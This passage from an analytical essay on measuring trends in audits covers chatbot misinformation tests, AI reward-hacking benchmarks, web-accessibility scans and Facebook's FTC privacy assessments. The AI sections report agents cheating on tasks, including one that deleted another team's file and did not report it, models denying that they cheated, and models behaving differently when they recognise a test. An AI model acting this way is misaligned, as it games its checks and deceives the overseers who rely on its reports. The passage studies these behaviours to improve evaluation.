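|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| False claims and refusals together | 49% | 25% | 35% |

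In July 2025, NewsGuard defined its "fail rate" as the combined share of false claims and refusals. By that definition, the chatbots improved over the year, from 49 to 35 per cent. But in September, NewsGuard (2025) counted only false claims and correctly announced that the average fail rate had doubled.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that developers had updated the chatbots to decline fewer questions and had given them access to the web. NewsGuard argues that they now draw on unreliable websites, including some that propagandists created for chatbots to use.

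A chatbot's error rate can rise because it answers more questions, even if its answers are as reliable as before. In August 2024 the chatbots repeated a falsehood in response to 18 per cent of all questions, or 26 per cent of the 69 per cent they answered. A year later they answered every question. If their answers had been as reliable as before, the error rate would have risen from 18 to 26 per cent. By this estimate, answering more questions accounts for about 8 points of the 17-point rise, and less accurate answers account for the other 9.

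That division assumes the questions chatbots declined in 2024 were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful. If chatbots in 2025 got 55 per cent of such questions wrong and did as well as before on the others, the entire rise would be due to chatbots no longer refusing to answer, since 55 per cent of 31 is 17.

Whether the chatbots became better or worse overall depends on how harmful a refusal is. If each false answer counts as 1 and each refusal as c, the harm per question was 0.18 + 0.31c in 2024 and 0.35 in 2025. These are equal when c is about 0.55, so the chatbots improved if a refusal is more than about half as bad as a false answer. Many people would put c much lower for a chatbot used to ask about elections or wars.

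### How certain is the doubling?

The Decoder gives August 2025 error rates for eight of the ten chatbots, from 10 per cent for Anthropic's Claude to 56.67 per cent for Inflection's model. Every rate corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 30, which suggests that NewsGuard put 30 prompts to each chatbot and collected 300 answers in all. Assume that it did the same in August 2024. The standard error of the difference between the two error rates is then

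√(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 300 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 300) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 17-point rise is 17 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 10 to 24 points. By this calculation, chance is a very poor explanation for the increase.

But the calculation treats the 300 answers as independent evidence, when the chatbots are all answering questions about the same few claims. If one claim is unusually convincing, or if nobody has yet published a correction, several chatbots are likely to repeat it. Suppose that NewsGuard uses ten claims a month and asks each chatbot about each claim in three ways. That makes 30 answers per claim. Statisticians allow for such clusters by multiplying the variance by

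1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per claim and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers about the same claim.

| Correlation between answers about one claim | Variance multiplied by | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 to 24 points |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 3 to 31 points |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | −1 to 35 points |

A correlation of 0.2 would make the year's increase compatible with no change. The true correlation can't be calculated from the published averages, but the results vary a lot from month to month. The rate of false claims jumped from 20 per cent in July 2025 to 35 per cent in August, nearly as much as the supposed change over the year. NewsGuard dropped one chatbot between the two months, but that can't explain the jump. Even if that chatbot had made no mistakes in July, the other ten would have averaged only 22 per cent.

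The choice of claims is a more likely reason. For its June audit, NewsGuard (2025) selected claims that were spreading online that month, on subjects such as the war between Israel and Iran. It found that chatbots performed poorly when events moved quickly and accurate reporting was scarce. The combined rate of false claims and refusals fell from 40 per cent in June to 25 per cent in July. Compared with August 2024, there was almost no increase in false claims by July 2025, but a near doubling by August 2025. Comparing averages of several months at each end would be much more reliable.

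Some changes in individual chatbots' results are harder to dismiss. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, corrected every false claim it was tested on in August 2024 but repeated almost half of those it was tested on a year later. Harder claims may explain part of the change, and NewsGuard's English results are weak evidence of how a chatbot performs in other languages. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found that false claims and refusals together made up more than 50 per cent of responses in Russian and in Chinese.

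### A first round of tests for cheating

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the program that scores its work or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

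The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) introduced the results with the question "The end of reward hacking?" A first round can't show that cheating is ending, because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

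A single audit can still compare older and newer models under the same conditions. In Gray Swan's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Because both models faced the same scenarios, this is better evidence of a difference between them than separate tests a year apart would be. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent of runs, all far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash may be a different kind of product from some of them. These results also show how much a developer's apparent record depends on which of its models the auditor picks.

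The next round will need to be precise to detect further improvement. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, or about 3.3 points either side of its score. If a later model's score is equally uncertain, the two scores would have to differ by about √2 × 3.3, or 4.7 points, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but only if the scenarios stay the same.

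The instructions must also stay the same. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios and found that results were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent when the instructions forbade it in stronger terms, although four models cheated more. If Gray Swan added a similar warning to its second round, cheating could fall by three-quarters even if developers had done nothing to reduce it.

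Working with other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, even though they rarely cheated when working alone. A second round would therefore have to keep the agents as isolated or connected as they were in the first, and use the same tools, number of attempts and rule for what counts as cheating. If Gray Swan changes any of these, it could rerun some of the 2026 models under the new conditions as a bridge round.

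Even an identical test can be easier for a more capable agent, which may finish a task honestly that its predecessor could complete only by cheating. Its cheating rate would then fall even if it would still cheat on a task it found as hard as its predecessor found this one. Gray Swan could check for this by adding harder scenarios and reporting their results separately.

Whether readers can trust a trend also depends on Gray Swan's independence. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. If Nvidia sees the questions, those benchmarks will not be held-out tests of its models.

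### Leaked answers, ceilings and recognised tests

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which may include old test questions and their answers. Suppose a model blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests in a safeguard test. If 30 of the requests end up in the next model's training data and that model learns to block all 30, its expected score is 86 (0.8 × 70 + 30), although it is no better at blocking unfamiliar requests.

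Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this. NewsGuard's fresh claims also offer some protection, but they change the difficulty of the audit every month.

Kouremetis shows how much access to answers can distort a score. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. They cheated partly by finding published solutions online, which the auditors could detect because the searches appeared in the record of each run. A model that had memorised a solution during training would not need to search, so its cheating would be harder to detect.

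Government testers have the same problem. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its evaluations of what models can do, and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in UK AISI's cyber tests did not admit to cheating when asked. Auditors therefore have to inspect the records of each run instead of relying on the model's account.

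A benchmark reaches its ceiling when models get almost everything right. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic called Cybench, a widely used cybersecurity benchmark, "saturated" because its model Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. Later models may be much more dangerous and still score about the same, so a flat trend on such a test is no evidence that the danger has stopped growing. In Gray Swan's cheating test, the limit is at the bottom of the scale, where lower scores are better. GPT-6.2 Astra can improve by at most 0.8 points but could get much worse.

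UK AISI's measure of expert time has no fixed maximum, which makes it more useful for assessing strong safeguards, but in practice the testers' budget limits it. If testers stop after 40 hours without success, they know only that the system withstood 40 hours of work. A system that could withstand 400 hours would get the same result.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a tester, as the Transluce experiment suggested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, auditors will measure a rate of 8 per cent. If the next model recognises 60 per cent, they will measure 4 per cent. The published rate has halved, but the two models behave identically in ordinary use.

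The evidence on how often this happens is limited. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. It found no model that openly reasoned about doing so without being told to, but in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The automated monitor used in the search could have missed models that did not put their reasoning into words. Such behaviour may also be harder to detect in future models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in pre-deployment tests, many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

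## Accessibility: annual scans of a million home pages, and audits that return to the same site

Websites, like AI models, tend to become more complex between audits. Every year since 2019, WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of a million popular websites for faults that make them harder for disabled people to use. The UK government audits far fewer sites, but it sends each public body a list of the faults it finds and later checks whether the body has fixed them.

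### What the scan can detect

WebAIM's WAVE software loads each page and checks its code for likely breaches of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard. WebAIM (2025) reported that six types made up 96 per cent of the errors WAVE detected: faint text, images without a text description, form fields without labels, empty links, empty buttons, and pages that do not declare their language. Blind people whose software reads pages aloud depend on these descriptions and labels.

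WebAIM (2019) estimated that automated tools could detect only around 25 per cent of possible accessibility breaches. WAVE can detect a missing image description, or one that is merely a file name, but not one that describes the wrong picture. The series therefore tracks only the faults that software can detect, and the rest may have followed a different trend.

Some websites install overlays, add-on programs meant to make a page more accessible automatically. Certain overlays alter WAVE's results, so WebAIM (2024) disabled those before testing. Otherwise, the spread of these overlays could have looked like an improvement in the websites themselves.

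### More errors per page, fewer per element

An element is a building block of a page, such as a heading, image, button or invisible box that holds other elements. The last column of the table shows the number of errors divided by the number of elements.

| Scan | Pages with detected failures | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 | 782 | 76 |
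| August 2019 | 98.0% | 59.1 | 816 | 72 |
| 2020 | 98.1% | 60.9 | 864 | 70 |
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 | 887 | 58 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 | 53 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 | 1,050 | 48 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 48 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 41 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 39 |

The figures up to 2025 come from WebAIM's own reports. For 2026, WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) confirms the rise from 51 to 56.1 errors per page. The share of failing pages comes from Ott's *This, Still Not for Everyone* (2026), and the number of elements from Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026). The number of elements grew by 14 per cent between 2025 and 2026. Priority Pixels gives the growth in a single year as 22.5 per cent, but that is the growth since 2024.

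Errors per page rose by 10 per cent in the last year. Because elements grew faster than errors, errors per element fell slightly:

51 ÷ 1,257 = 4.06 per cent in 2025, and 56.1 ÷ 1,437 = 3.90 per cent in 2026.

WebAIM concludes from the number of errors per page that the web is "less accessible than it was a year ago". Since its first report, it has distrusted errors per element, which it calls error density. A developer can lower the density by adding elements that do nothing for the visitor. If a redesign of a page with 50 errors among 1,000 elements adds 1,000 invisible boxes and 20 errors, the density falls from 5 to 3.5 per cent, but a disabled visitor faces 70 errors instead of 50.

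Errors per page is the better measure of what a visitor is likely to encounter. To judge whether developers have become more careful, it would be better to divide each type of error by the number of chances to make it than to divide all errors by the total number of page elements. WebAIM's figures allow this for images. In 2019 the average home page had 36.7 images, and 33.6 per cent of them had no description. In 2025 it had 58.6 images, and 18.5 per cent had none. Developers were leaving out descriptions little more than half as often, but the number of undescribed images on the average page had fallen only from about 12 to 11.

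The same choice arises with AI products. If a chatbot gives half as many dangerous answers per million requests but receives three times as many requests, its safeguards have improved, yet it gives 50 per cent more dangerous answers in total.

The share of pages with detected failures helps estimate how many pages could pass an automated test. It is a poor measure of progress because a page that goes from 60 errors to one still counts as a failure. WebAIM's 2025 report also found that pages with few errors had improved over several years while pages with many had become worse, a split that neither the failure rate nor the average number of errors shows.

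### A different million each year

The share of failing pages rose by 1.1 percentage points in the latest scan. Ott suggests that a statistician would probably consider this normal variation, but sampling error is not a plausible explanation. With a million pages in each scan, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.06 points between two years. A change in the list of websites or in WAVE could explain the rise.

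Whether accessibility appears to have declined also depends on the baseline year. The share of failing pages was the same in 2026 as in 2024, and errors per page were slightly lower, so 2025 may have been an unusually good year.

WebAIM draws up a new list of popular sites for each annual scan and has changed the rankings it uses. WebAIM (2020) added sites from Alexa's ranking to its earlier sources. In 2024 it switched to the Tranco ranking, and the new list had fewer addresses that people never visit directly, such as image servers.

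Changes in the list of sites scanned can shift the average number of errors, as Chinese websites show. The 2024 scan included 20,999 home pages with .cn addresses, which averaged 107.7 errors. The 2025 scan included only 4,506, which averaged 73.8. Without the .cn pages, the overall average would have fallen from 55.7 to 50.9, a drop of 4.8 instead of 5.8. The .cn pages, about 2 per cent of the 2024 scan, therefore accounted for about a sixth of the apparent improvement.

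Pages in Indonesian changed even more abruptly, from an average of 130.8 errors in 2024 to 54.9 in 2025. Indonesian developers are unlikely to have removed more than half their errors in a year, so the two scans probably covered different kinds of site. Comparing only the sites that appear in both years, as with the nine companies in the transparency index, would remove this problem.

WebAIM also updates WAVE. WebAIM's *Archive for 2019* (2019) lists a post about "significant" updates in October, between the second and third scans. In 2024 WebAIM warned that more comprehensive tests, together with the new list, might explain some of that year's changes. Errors per page had risen from 50 to 56.8, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the tests, the list or the websites, because all three changed together. A bridge round would take little work here, since WebAIM could run the old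 and new versions of WAVE on the same pages in the same week.

A small change in a scoring rule can affect the trend. WebAIM (2021) listed three coding methods that counted as labelling a form field, and WebAIM (2022) listed four. The share of unlabelled fields fell from 45 to 39 per cent between those reports, and some of the fall may be due to the broader rule.

Revised guidelines have probably had less effect on WebAIM's error counts. WCAG 2.2, published in October 2023, added six requirements, but the same six types of error made up about 96 per cent of the total both before and after its publication. All other types accounted for only about 2 of the 51 errors per page in 2025, so new requirements could hardly explain a change of 5 or 6 errors per page.

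The August 2019 scan may be the closest WebAIM has come to testing the same million pages twice. A note on the February report calls it a re-analysis of "these million pages". In the August report, WebAIM (2019) wrote only that it had used the same sampling techniques and methods, and did not say how many pages it tested both times. The overlap was probably large, because people could look up how a website's home page had changed over the six months.

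Errors per page fell by 1 per cent in those six months, while the share of failing pages rose slightly. WebAIM found it difficult to say whether accessibility had improved. In later years, errors per page often rose or fell by 10 per cent or more. Changes to the list and to WAVE may explain some of that difference, but websites also had twice as long to change between those annual scans.

WebAIM's *Alexa 100 Update 2* (2019) covers a much smaller set that is certainly fixed, the same 100 home pages tested in 2011, 2017 and 2019. Most were still very popular, but the set also included MySpace, a social network long past its peak, whose errors had risen from 10 to 160. A fixed set is best for finding out whether particular websites have improved. As it ages, though, it becomes less representative of the websites people use, and a new list is better for measuring those.

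### What the UK government finds when it returns

British regulations require public bodies to make their websites accessible. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) describes audits from January 2022 to September 2024. Auditors test a site, send the organisation a list of faults and normally allow 12 weeks for repairs. They then retest the listed faults but not the whole site.

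Most sites get a simplified test, in which an auditor runs automated software on a small selection of pages and checks some things by hand. The manual checks find problems outside WebAIM's six common types. On 76 per cent of these sites, for example, people using a keyboard could not always see which link or button they had selected. Detailed tests cover more pages and every relevant requirement.

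| Type of test | Faults found | Faults fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified (1,151 websites) | 26,171 | 13,882 | 53% |
| Detailed (52 websites) | 2,736 | 1,857 | 68% |
| Mobile (21 apps) | 880 | 743 | 84% |
| **Total** | **29,787** | **16,482** | **55%** |

The fix rate for simplified tests depends heavily on how the analyst counts 8,596 faults that nobody retested. The Government Digital Service says these were not retested because the organisation had removed the page or site, or had not responded. Organisations fixed 79 per cent of the faults that auditors did retest. The rate for all faults would be 53 per cent if the rest all remained, and 86 per cent if they had all gone. A later report could therefore show a large improvement only because auditors retested more of the faults.

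The report's summary also gives the share of faults still unfixed at the retest as 12.4 per cent. That figure is too low because the summary divides the 3,693 unfixed faults from simplified tests by the total number of faults from all three types of test. For simplified tests alone, the share is 14.1 per cent.

The Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* (2021) reports that 59 per cent of websites given a simplified test passed in 2020–21. The pass rate rose to 70 per cent in 2022–24. Some sites pass with faults still in place, because a site passes if its owner has either fixed the faults or has a short-term plan to fix those that remain.

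In 2022–24 only about a third of sites were acceptable at the 12-week retest, and the rate reached 70 per cent after further correspondence with the auditors. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that spending more time on this correspondence contributed to the increase, so the later rate partly reflects the auditors' persistence.

The mix of organisations also changed, which probably hid some of the improvement. Education bodies' share of simplified tests grew from 4 to 31 per cent, and they had the lowest pass rate in 2022–24, at 64 per cent. With the earlier mix of sectors, the pass rate in 2022–24 would have been about 73 per cent instead of 70.

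Revised guidelines affected the British counts more than WebAIM's. In 2020–21, 23.5 per cent of the faults in detailed tests were parsing errors, a kind of mistake in a page's code. WCAG 2.2 dropped the requirement covering these errors, and auditors stopped reporting them in October 2023. The average number of faults per detailed test barely changed, from 52 to 53, but the average excluding parsing errors rose from about 40 to 49. The Government Digital Service warns that changes in testing and recording prevent a direct comparison of the two periods, so both the steady total and the rise in other faults are weak evidence of whether websites became worse.

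### Repairing a list of faults

An organisation can repair every fault an auditor lists without changing how it builds websites. If a council's website has 500 pages with three faults on each, an audit of ten pages will list 30 faults. The council could fix those 30 by editing only the ten pages, which would leave 1,470 faults on the rest of the site. If the faults come from a template that all the pages share, correcting it may remove all 1,500. The fix rate is 100 per cent in both cases. Real audits probably fall between these extremes, since the Central Digital and Data Office found that many faults came from shared templates.

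Neither kind of repair prevents new faults. Staff who have corrected the template may still publish a video without captions the following week, and a retest limited to the faults found earlier would miss it. The Government Digital Service notes that an organisation can lose its knowledge of accessibility when staff leave or change roles.

The state of a website when auditors first test it is better evidence of how its owner normally works. By that measure, there was little progress between 2020–21 and 2022–24. Simplified tests found no faults on 8 of nearly 600 websites in the first period and on 10 of 1,151 in the second. Each site must also publish a statement listing its known accessibility problems. At the initial test, only 7 per cent of sites had a compliant statement in the first period, as did 8 per cent of those given a simplified test in the second. After the auditors intervened,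 the figures rose to 80 and 65 per cent. The two periods covered mostly different organisations, so these figures can't show whether any particular one improved.

Once reported faults have been fixed, only a search for new ones can show a wider improvement, whether in a website or an AI model. The Government Digital Service retested a random sample of previously tested sites from scratch. For the 47 sites where it compared two simplified tests, the average number of faults per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0. This is the best evidence in the British data that public bodies were building better websites, because the second test was not limited to the faults already reported. The evidence is still uncertain because the testing methods had changed, the early records were less complete and some organisations had completely redesigned their sites.

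Only 3 of the 47 sites had no faults at the second test. The number that passed after the repair period was 23 both times, because six sites went from failing to passing and six did the reverse.

Some of the fall in faults per page might have happened without the audits. In WebAIM's scans, .uk home pages, which include those of businesses as well as public bodies, averaged 50.1 errors in 2020 and 41.7 in 2024, a fall of 17 per cent. Faults per page on the 47 audited sites fell by 39 per cent. The larger fall suggests that the audits helped, but the tests and samples differ too much to estimate the size of the effect from the gap. Similar public bodies that the auditors first tested in 2022–24 would be a better comparison group. If their sites also averaged about 2.0 faults per page, the earlier audits probably made little lasting difference.

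## Privacy: Facebook's repeated clean assessments, and an index that compares years

British auditors tested public websites against an international standard that the websites' owners had not written. Facebook, however, wrote much of the standard for the regular outside checks of its privacy practices that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required. It received three favourable reports in a row, covering years in which a researcher sold data on tens of millions of Facebook users to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica.

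### What the settlement required

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011) lists eight alleged violations by Facebook. One was that the company told users they could restrict some information to their friends, when the apps those friends used could also get it. To settle the case, Facebook agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an outside professional assess it after about six months and then every two years for twenty years. The order took effect in August 2012.

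The full text, printed in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (2012), let Facebook choose the assessor, subject to approval by an FTC official. It does not mention fees, but Facebook almost certainly paid for the assessments, because it had to obtain them itself and the accounting firm it chose, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), called Facebook "our client". Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but later ones only if the agency asked.

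The assessor had to follow "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession". Each report had to describe Facebook's privacy controls (its procedures for protecting users' information) and explain why they suited the company. The assessor also had to certify that the controls had worked well enough throughout the period to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. The order did not specify which tests to run or how many failures to allow.

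### How much the assessor relied on Facebook

*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examines the redacted public copies of the assessments that similar FTC orders required of Facebook and Google. Both companies had chosen a type of audit called an attestation, in which management makes assertions about its controls and the assessor reports whether the evidence supports them. Management also selects the criteria for the audit.

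Facebook (2015) told the FTC that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined its privacy programme. Facebook said it had used the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles as a benchmark, but Gray found that its assertions did not follow them. This did not breach the FTC's order, because the profession only recommended the principles.

Gray cites a security expert who compared a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete builds the bar and chooses its height. The certifier confirms only that the athlete cleared it.

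PwC did more than repeat what Facebook told it. Its reports had a section on the tests it performed, and in 2017 it confirmed that it had tested the controls. It is hard to know how demanding those tests were, because the redactions hide much of the detail and, as Gray points out, what auditors call an "inquiry" test can consist of asking employees questions.

To illustrate the difference, another expert whom Gray quotes contrasts a reviewer who checks that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords with one who tries to open an account with a weak password. A comparable test of Facebook would have been to submit an app that asked for far more data than it needed. Facebook would probably have failed, if the government's later account is right. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed on the FTC's behalf, alleges that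 the company routinely granted apps broad access without checking whether they needed it.

### Favourable reports and the Cambridge Analytica timeline

| Period assessed | PwC's conclusion | What happened in the period |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to February 2013 | Favourable | Facebook removed a warning that friends could share a user's information with apps |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | Favourable | An app collected the data that went to Cambridge Analytica |
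| February 2015 to February 2017 | Favourable | Facebook learned that a researcher had sold the data |
| February 2017 to February 2019 | Unfavourable | The misuse became public and the FTC reopened its investigation |

Critics focused on the third report. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* places Cambridge Analytica's acquisition of the data in the period covered by the third report. But Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) dates the app's collection of the data to 2014, in the period covered by the second.

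In the third report, in April 2017, PwC said that Facebook's controls were effective. This is also troubling because, according to the SEC (2019), the US financial regulator, Facebook knew by December 2015 that the researcher had improperly sold the data. The public copy of the report does not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale.

Facebook also had earlier warnings about apps. In September 2013 it examined a group of them and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. The following April, Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it let existing apps continue for another year. More than two dozen developers kept some access after that, a few until June 2018.

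Facebook rarely screened developers in advance, so users' privacy depended on Facebook punishing those who misused data. The most damaging allegation in the Department of Justice's complaint is that the speed and severity of the punishment depended partly on how much the developer was worth to Facebook, and that Facebook never told its assessor this. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

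The complaint also describes an automated tool that checked whether each app had a working link to a privacy policy. Nobody at Facebook checked whether the policy complied with the company's rules. An assessor could have tested the tool repeatedly and found that it always worked, without learning whether the apps protected users' privacy.

### Why three passes were weak evidence

A favourable report is informative only if a company with poor practices would probably have failed. Suppose a reader thinks a privacy programme is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one passes 95 per cent of the time.

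| Chance that a bad programme passes | Chance that the programme is good after one pass | After three independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | More than 99% |
| 50% | 66% | 87% |
| 90% | 51% | 54% |

If nine in ten bad programmes pass, three favourable reports should barely change the reader's opinion. Even the last column overstates the evidence for Facebook, because its reports were not independent of one another. PwC assessed controls that Facebook had defined, and if Facebook withheld the same fact each time, PwC would have missed it each time. In the extreme case, if a company that passes once always passes again, three reports provide no more evidence than one.

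PwC's overall conclusion was also close to pass or fail, so Facebook's practices could have improved or worsened considerably between 2013 and 2017 without changing it. The results for individual controls would have been more useful, but Facebook could change the controls between rounds. In 2015, for instance, it added one for the privacy risks of buying other companies.

FTC staff were concerned that the 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with the companies it bought, according to emails obtained by EPIC (2018), a privacy group. PwC replied that its assessment excluded businesses that Facebook owned but ran independently, although it had tested any Facebook controls they used. The staff raised similar concerns about the 2017 report. The FTC could question a report's scope, but both times it did so after the two-year period the report covered had ended.

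Ireland's data protection regulator, which reviewed Facebook in 2011 and 2012, found much more to fix than PwC did. Gray notes that it required 45 specific privacy changes. The regulator applied European law, so its results are not directly comparable with PwC's, but they suggest that an auditor that set its own questions could find many faults.

The unfavourable 2019 report shows that Facebook could fail an assessment. PwC found that the company had not properly authorised developers and lacked an appropriate procedure for handling privacy incidents. PwC could not complete its examination, but said it would otherwise have concluded that the controls were not effective enough.

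Facebook's privacy practices may have been improving when its result fell, although the four results alone suggest that they became worse after 2017. The Department of Justice dates the inconsistent enforcement back to 2012, and cites a Facebook vice-president's description of a "massive cultural shift" towards enforcement, which began only after March 2018. PwC was working amid congressional hearings and a reopened FTC investigation, and closer scrutiny explains the lower result better than a sudden decline in practice would.

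### Was the assessment ever meant to catch this?

PwC has a reasonable defence. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes an audit, which uses predefined criteria, from an assessment, which certifies that a company meets a standard it set itself. "Reasonable assurance" also isn't a guarantee. An assessor who tests a company's stated controls can't be expected to find every developer who secretly breaks the company's rules, especially if the company conceals how it enforces them.

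But the FTC had led people to expect more. In a reply to a public comment on the settlement, the FTC (2012) called the assessments "privacy audits". In another reply, which Gray quotes, it said they would be an effective way to monitor Facebook's compliance.

The defence is also more convincing for the sale of the data than for the weak controls on apps. The first count in the FTC's original complaint concerned apps' access to friends' information, so an assessor had good reason to test that access closely. The FTC seems to have lost confidence in PwC. Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) quotes a letter in which FTC chairman Joe Simons wrote that the agency had "effectively removed" insufficiently rigorous assessors, "in this case and others", by not approving them again.

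### What changed after 2019

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new rules into force the following April.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and an independent board committee |
| Use of management's statements | No specific limit | Findings may not rely primarily on them |
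| What the assessor must report | Whether the controls work | Whether they work, any gaps or weaknesses, and the evidence for each finding |
| What Facebook must tell the assessor | Not specified | All material facts |
| Which reports go to the FTC | The first, and others on request | All of them |

Several of these rules address failures of the old system. According to an FTC summary, the assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing. The order requires Facebook to base developers' penalties on the seriousness of their violations, their history and the law, which rules out leniency for big advertisers. The assessments now cover WhatsApp, which Facebook owns. Facebook must also report to the assessor and the FTC whenever it confirms that an outside company has misused the data of 500 or more users.

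If Facebook changes a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor must judge the new version for the time it was in use and explain the basis for that judgement separately. This makes the trend easier to interpret, because a reader with the full report could distinguish a change in the safeguard from a change in the result.

Under the order, Facebook still chooses its own assessor. Researchers have tested the effects of this arrangement in experiments on pollution audits. The board committee and the FTC can reject Facebook's choice, and Facebook needs the committee's consent to dismiss an assessor. This should make it harder to replace one for being too critical.

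Evidence of the new order's effect is limited. Protti (2021) wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of Facebook's approach to privacy, but Protti was the company's chief privacy officer for products. The first assessor's report under the new order was more mixed. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes significant "gaps and weaknesses" in a framework that the company was rebuilding to be "appropriately comprehensive".

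The new order requires the assessor to look for gaps, which the old one did not, so the 2021 report is better treated as a new baseline than as a decline from the clean report of 2017. The assessor's willingness to record faults in the first round is also some evidence that the assessment had improved. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether Facebook then fixed those faults, because the public copies are still redacted. The FTC has since sought to change the order again, and its *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a January 2025 decision about its authority to do so.

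### Comparing years on the questions that stayed the same

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that scores large technology and telecommunications companies, avoids two weaknesses of the Facebook assessments. It chooses the questions itself, and it publishes a score for each indicator instead of a single overall opinion. The indicators cover what companies disclose about their governance and their policies on privacy and freedom of expression.

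For its 2020 edition, the programme also expanded its indicators from 35 to 58, adding questions about algorithms and targeted advertising. To measure change since the previous edition, it compared companies only on indicators that remained comparable.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. In the first edition, a company averages 56 per cent on 25 indicators that the researchers later keep and 80 per cent on five that they later drop, for a total of 60 per cent. In the next edition, it averages 60 per cent on the 25 kept indicators and 30 per cent on 25 new ones, for a total of 45 per cent. Its published score falls by 15 points, even though its average on the indicators used in both editions rises by 4 points.

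The 45 per cent result better measures how the company performs against current expectations, while the 4-point rise better measures whether it has changed. The 2025 transparency index for AI developers kept too few of its old indicators for a comparison this robust.

A trend based only on comparable indicators covers only the older topics. If the invented company had begun using personal data more intrusively in its advertising, the 4-point rise would not reflect it. Companies also have more time to prepare for questions that stay the same. When a question is reworded, the researchers have to decide whether it is close enough to the old one to be comparable.

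An index of published policies might also have missed Facebook's problem with apps. The company's rules already prohibited developers from passing users' data to advertising networks or data brokers. Someone scoring the text of those rules could fairly have given Facebook credit for them in every round, even though the company enforced them more leniently against developers who brought in money.

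## Payment-card security: passing the annual audit and lapsing before the next

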